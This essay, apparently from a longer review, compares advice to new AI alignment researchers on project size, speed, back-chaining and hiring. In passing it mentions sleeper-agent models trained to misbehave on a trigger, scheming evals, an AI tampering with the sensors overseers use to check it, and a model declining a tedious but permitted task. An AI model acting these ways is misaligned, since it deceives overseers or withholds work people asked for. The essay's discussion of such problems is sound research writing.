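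Hobbhahn and Cotton-Barratt also seem to disagree about evals. Hobbhahn expects AI to take them over early, while Cotton-Barratt counts designing them as conceptual work and says it is often the hardest part of empirical research. The starter guide's distinction mostly resolves this, since running an eval is execution and deciding what it should measure is not. But the guide recommended evals to beginners because most of the work was execution, which AI agents now do well. The time estimates in the 2025 list are probably too long for anyone who uses these agents.

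The same change affects the applicant with the three-month project. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) writes that an AI agent can now take a research idea and return a finished paper. He says the results in his field, AI for games and creativity, are typically solid and boring, but until recently a PhD student could have published a similar paper as a respectable first one.

To use invented numbers, suppose one applicant in five is good enough, and that 60 percent of the good applicants and 10 percent of the others have a finished project. An applicant with a project then has a 60 percent chance of being good enough, and one without has a 10 percent chance. If agents raise those shares to 90 and 60 percent, the chance falls to 27 percent for an applicant with a project and 6 percent for one without. Having a project then helps an applicant much less, though not having one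 counts against them even more.

Employers will have to rely more on what people can explain, and Hobbhahn already thought interviews were good at revealing this. Togelius calls it "understanding debt" when agents have done so much of a project that the researcher no longer knows what is going on. The researcher then can't make informed decisions and gives the agents worse instructions. Togelius advises people to write at least the first draft of a paper themselves, to test whether they understand the project. He also thinks people learn something from implementing an algorithm that they don't learn from having an agent do it. The students in his classes all have the same tools, and those who hand in the best work typically understand it best.

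A small first project still shows beginners whether they like the work, and it teaches them something if they do enough of it themselves. That makes a replication done partly by hand worth the extra days, even when an agent could finish it overnight. For work meant to impress an employer, choosing what to measure and checking the measurement now matter more than running it. According to *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a follow-up to Apollo's scheming work, the automated measures researchers use are unreliable in ways that show up only when someone reads the transcripts. Beginners can do that reading, but Togelius expects agents to be much better at designing and running research within a year, so checking may not stay a human job for long.

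## Where other researchers agree and disagree

Researchers who experiment on existing AI models give newcomers much the same advice as Hobbhahn, often in more detail. Some researchers who work on alignment theory think such advice leads people to the wrong problems. None of the guides below is a reply to him, but their writers read the same forums and sometimes the same essays, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had had no contact.

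### Smaller and faster projects

In 2025 Neel Nanda advised people entering interpretability research to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, and then to work in sprints of one or two weeks. In one of his exercises for the first month, the beginner runs 32 happy and 32 sad prompts through a small language model and subtracts the average internal activity on the sad prompts from the average on the happy ones. Adding the difference back while the model writes should make its text happier, and a second model can score whether it does. The beginner can spot a mistake quickly because the score should go up.

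Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly people find out whether they did well. Feedback takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding when to drop a project, and months for coming up with good ideas. He wants beginners to start with the skills that get fast feedback and to use other people's ideas, for instance by extending a published paper.

Nanda is more relaxed than Hobbhahn about planning and finishing. He tells people that they don't need a plan for their first small projects as long as they are learning, and that they needn't write them up. After each later sprint, he advises them to switch to something else unless it is going very well. Hobbhahn wants a written plan and an early decision to publish. Much of the difference comes from the length of the projects, since Nanda has days in mind and Hobbhahn has months. Nanda does want people to write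 up the sprints that go well, and thinks good public work is a newcomer's best credential.

Nanda also defends exploration, which Hobbhahn treated with some suspicion. In Nanda's account, a researcher chooses a problem, explores it, tests hypotheses and then writes up the result. The aim of exploring is to gain information. He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis, when they don't yet know enough to form one. They still have to choose between experiments, so he tells them to keep asking whether they are learning enough for the time they spend. This avoids most of what worried Hobbhahn about exploring without a plan.

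In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez, who runs experiments on language models, assigns percentages to what he looks for in a collaborator. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70 percent, split into 45 for implementation speed and 25 for the ability to make things work. Setting the project's direction counts for 20 percent, clear communication for 5, and everything else for 5. He considers someone to be doing very well if they discuss an idea with him one day and can tell him the next day whether it worked.

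Perez tries the quickest version of an idea first. A researcher who wonders whether a language model can do something starts by sending 10 to 100 messages in an ordinary chat window. If that fails, they add worked examples to the prompt, then generate several answers and keep the best, then train the model on examples. They use reinforcement learning only as a last resort. Experiments should take no more than about 16 hours, so that the researcher can run one overnight and plan the next in the morning. Perez thinks choosing quick tests this way can bring ten times as much information in the same time. He credits the underlying principle to Steinhardt's essay on reducing uncertainty quickly, so his agreement with Steinhardt isn't independent support for it.

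The weights apply to someone working on a project with a supervisor. Perez says that he often sets the direction himself when a collaborator is new, and he sees their results every week. Someone working alone has to set the direction, and nobody else knows how good their work is until they publish it. So Hobbhahn is probably right to put far more weight on writing for independent researchers. Perez also says that he was still slow at implementing ideas about six months into research, and that most people need 6 to 18 months of practice to do well on his list. A new researcher with a six-month grant will therefore probably be slow for much of it.

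A fast experiment is useful only if it tests what the researcher thinks it tests. Lawrence Chan, in *my most common advice for junior researchers* (2026), recommends quick sanity checks, such as looking at a typical example from the data and a few outliers. Suppose language models score zero at writing out every move of the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 1,023 moves. Chan shows an answer in which Claude Opus 4 called the task "extremely tedious and error prone" and declined, but showed that it could implement the algorithm. Reading that one answer would tell a researcher that the zero may reflect refusal more than inability. Chan has also worked on research where the models' reasoning was accidentally disabled.

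These checks fill a gap in Hobbhahn's stopping test, since a beginner whose code has a bug may be confident that the idea has failed. The beginner should spend a few minutes reading the raw outputs before deciding to quit. Chan adds that a researcher who turns a five-minute check into three hours of building a system to classify every output has taken the advice too far. Chan's earlier collection, *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, includes the advice to "touch reality as soon as possible" and a warning that some readers will need the opposite.

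### When the important problem gives no quick result

Most of this concerns how to do a project once someone has chosen it. Researchers choose projects mainly by forward-chaining, which means extending work that already looks promising, or by back-chaining, which means reasoning back from what a full solution would need. Hobbhahn asks for a theory of change, which requires some back-chaining, but the replications and small evals he recommends to beginners mostly extend existing work.

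John Wentworth wants newcomers to do much more back-chaining. He wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* in 2021, before Hobbhahn published any of his advice. He thinks the field still lacks the right way to frame its problems, so it needs people who aren't committed to existing agendas. He tells them to start with two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He thinks the most common mistake among newcomers is to have no idea what the main obstacles are or how their work would help remove them. He also advises them to use knowledge that other alignment researchers lack. His own ideas drew on systems biology and economics, among other subjects.

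Hobbhahn accepted part of this in 2022 when he named Wentworth as someone who should work independently. But Hobbhahn meant him as an exception to a general caution, whereas Wentworth was describing the kind of person he thought the field needed. They agree about writing in public. Wentworth expects most newcomers to convince funders through posts that show they understand the problem and have a strategy, and says this is why a grant application takes him only a day. He received his first grant about a year after leaving his job in late 2018, though he thought someone with his background and a clear direction could get one in a few months.

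By December 2024 Wentworth believed that most of the field was working on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each join a programme or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people rely on is misleading. After a few months she understands why this is hard, realises that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

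The argument runs as follows:

1. Some of the most important problems give no quick results. A capable person can work on one for months and have nothing to show.
2. Researchers and funders can easily see whether a project produced something. They can hardly measure whether it made a catastrophe less likely.
3. People on the easier problems therefore tend to continue, while people on the hard ones give up or lose their funding.
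4. Over time most of the field works on easier problems, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

A small filter can greatly change which problems people work on. In an invented example, 100 newcomers choose hard problems and 100 choose easier ones. After six months, 5 of the first group and 60 of the second have results. If only those 65 people stay, 92 percent of them work on easier problems, even though nobody decided that these mattered more.

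Wentworth adds that people turn away from hard problems before anyone selects them out. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to an easier version of the problem. Later she justifies this, for example as a step towards the full problem.

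Wentworth acknowledges that his four steps don't show that the easier problems are the wrong ones. For that he relies on his low opinion of most current research, which he assumes in the post without arguing for it. Alice follows Hobbhahn's advice when she finds out early that she is making no progress and stops. The harm comes afterwards, if she leaves nothing behind and an employer prefers Bob because he has a finished project. Hobbhahn's advice to publish failures would help with the lost work, since an account of why Alice got stuck could save the next person months, but his account of hiring makes the employer's preference for Bob a bigger problem.

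Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who tried to solve the hard problem of alignment for about a decade, wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) for people who want to attempt it anyway. He warns them that less money and fewer jobs and mentors are available for this work because other people find the problems hard to see and judge. He thinks minds are too large and strange to understand through tidy experiments and mathematics alone.

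His main exercise is a game called Builder/Breaker, in which people propose a way to build a safe AI system and then look for the reason it can't work. He tells beginners to use full proposals, because with partial ones they won't learn to notice when a proposal only moves the hard part somewhere else. He wants them to play five or ten times as much as they otherwise would.

Like Hobbhahn, Benson-Tilsen wants people to look for information early, by questioning their key assumptions "early and often", because a false one can misdirect years of work. But he expects the information to come from argument, whereas Hobbhahn relies on experiments and the opinions of senior researchers. Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to defer to senior people as little as possible. The weakness of his method is that a person can reject a good proposal for a bad reason and never run an experiment that would reveal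 the mistake.

A commenter pointed out that the ability to do such work is also hard to recognize, perhaps even for the person who has it. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem and said he had no clear answer. He thought the obvious test was to pay newcomers for one to four years of fresh investigation, which is expensive for everyone. He had suggested to about ten people that they take an ordinary job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and do more if it went well. He didn't know whether this had worked for anyone, except perhaps a few who ended up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including himself. He guessed that most people instead adopt the opinions common where they work.

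In his starter pack, Hobbhahn asks for close to five hours a week, so a newcomer could try both approaches at once, but it is hard to know when to stop. A year without progress looks much the same to someone who needs three more years as to someone who will never succeed. Hobbhahn's stopping test will usually point to quitting in both cases, which is right for most people but wrong for the few Benson-Tilsen hopes to reach. Benson-Tilsen thinks most people notice fairly soon that they are getting nowhere. He doesn't especially recommend that anyone try, and says his advice isn't for people who mainly want a job.

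### Replies from people who run experiments

Perez agrees that his way of choosing projects won't suit everyone. After an interview in which he recommended both approaches, he added that people who don't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. He favours forward-chaining partly because he thinks some existing agendas are fairly promising but understaffed. On some of them, he thinks a team that works quickly and well could double the amount of good research. Anyone who thinks these agendas have little promise, or already get too much attention, should choose projects another way. Perez cites his work on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears, as an example of his own back-chaining.

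Perez guesses that part of the disagreement is about whether alignment research has a greater shortage of ideas or of people to carry them out. If so, Perez's reason for forward-chaining gets weaker as AI agents run more of the experiments, because execution becomes less scarce.

In *Part 2* of a series of short forum posts, a newcomer who had recently started an alignment programme was sure that the field was short of people. The newcomer had by then heard plenty of good project ideas, and reckoned that coming up with an idea takes between ten seconds and an hour, while carrying it out takes between ten hours and a year of full-time work. The post also describes an attitude the newcomer picked up from LessWrong, that serious people should sit down and work out how to align a superintelligence. This led to "doing nothing or something just tangentially related". The newcomer thinks the attitude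 pushes beginners away from earlier research, well-scoped projects, experiments and simplified versions of a problem, all of which alignment researchers turned out to rely on.

The author presented these as harmful interpretations, and agreed with many of the arguments behind them. One commenter replied that when experiments aren't possible, switching to a different problem doesn't help solve the original one. That is true, but the author hadn't been solving the original problem either. The author suggests that people who don't know what to work on choose one researcher and read a dozen or more of their posts line by line, until they understand the view of the problem behind them. This tends to lead to project ideas. The author spent much of the programme's first week doing this with posts by Evan Hubinger, who also mentored Hobbhahn.

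Others defended work on the easier problems. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of problems people can make progress on. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, thought it silly to dismiss most current research, and noted that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour can influence policy even when the science is unexciting. Another commenter sympathized with Wentworth's view of much current work, but compared him with older researchers in language and vision who insisted that neural networks were missing the essence of the problem.

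Those researchers were wrong, but the comparison is only partly reassuring. Anyone could measure whether neural networks were getting better at recognising images, but an alignment method that works on today's models might fail on much more capable ones, and nobody can test that until such models exist.

### Which readers need which advice

Akash and Thomas Larsen partly agree with both sides in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022), which they wrote two months before Hobbhahn's essay on independent research. Like Hobbhahn, they think newcomers wait too long to contribute because they want to read everything first, and start projects of three months or more without a clear theory of change. They also warn against spending years on mathematics and computer science, and claim that newcomers can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to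 a year.

But they also warn against working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole. Their remedy is close to Benson-Tilsen's game. Newcomers, perhaps with a few friends, propose solutions to the whole problem, break them, patch them and repeat. The exercise is meant to help people form their own views and see which obstacles keep coming up, and the solutions aren't expected to be any good. A beginner could do this for a weekend before a small empirical project and would then better understand why the project might matter.

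Akash and Larsen add that people can overcorrect for each trap. Someone who has read for a year needs to be told to start a project, but someone who keeps starting projects may need to learn some mathematics. General advice isn't tailored to either reader, and people may well prefer advice that encourages what they already tend to do.

Career stage also matters. Geoffrey Miller commented on Akash's post that many alignment experts seem to assume every newcomer is in their early twenties with no other expertise. He thought people who had already had successful careers would be less likely to defer to authority or to blame themselves when they don't understand something. But they can make a different mistake, thinking that alignment would progress much faster if everyone understood the field they came from. Miller admitted he had done this himself.

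Wentworth also prefers people with more experience, and in 2024 wrote that progress on the core problems takes roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. Gaining those skills takes many years longer than Akash and Larsen's estimate, but their estimate was for reaching the frontier, not making progress there. For someone with that background, using knowledge that the field lacks, as Wentworth advises, is probably more valuable than doing another replication. A student has less of that knowledge, and small projects are a way to build it up without much time or effort.

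In the notes from autumn 2026, Madeleine L adds a condition to the advice to do things with other people. People can update their views quickly only if they already hold some, so a newcomer who runs experiments without any opinion about what they will show, or why it matters, has no views for the results to change. Madeleine L also treats the advice itself as a set of possibilities to test.
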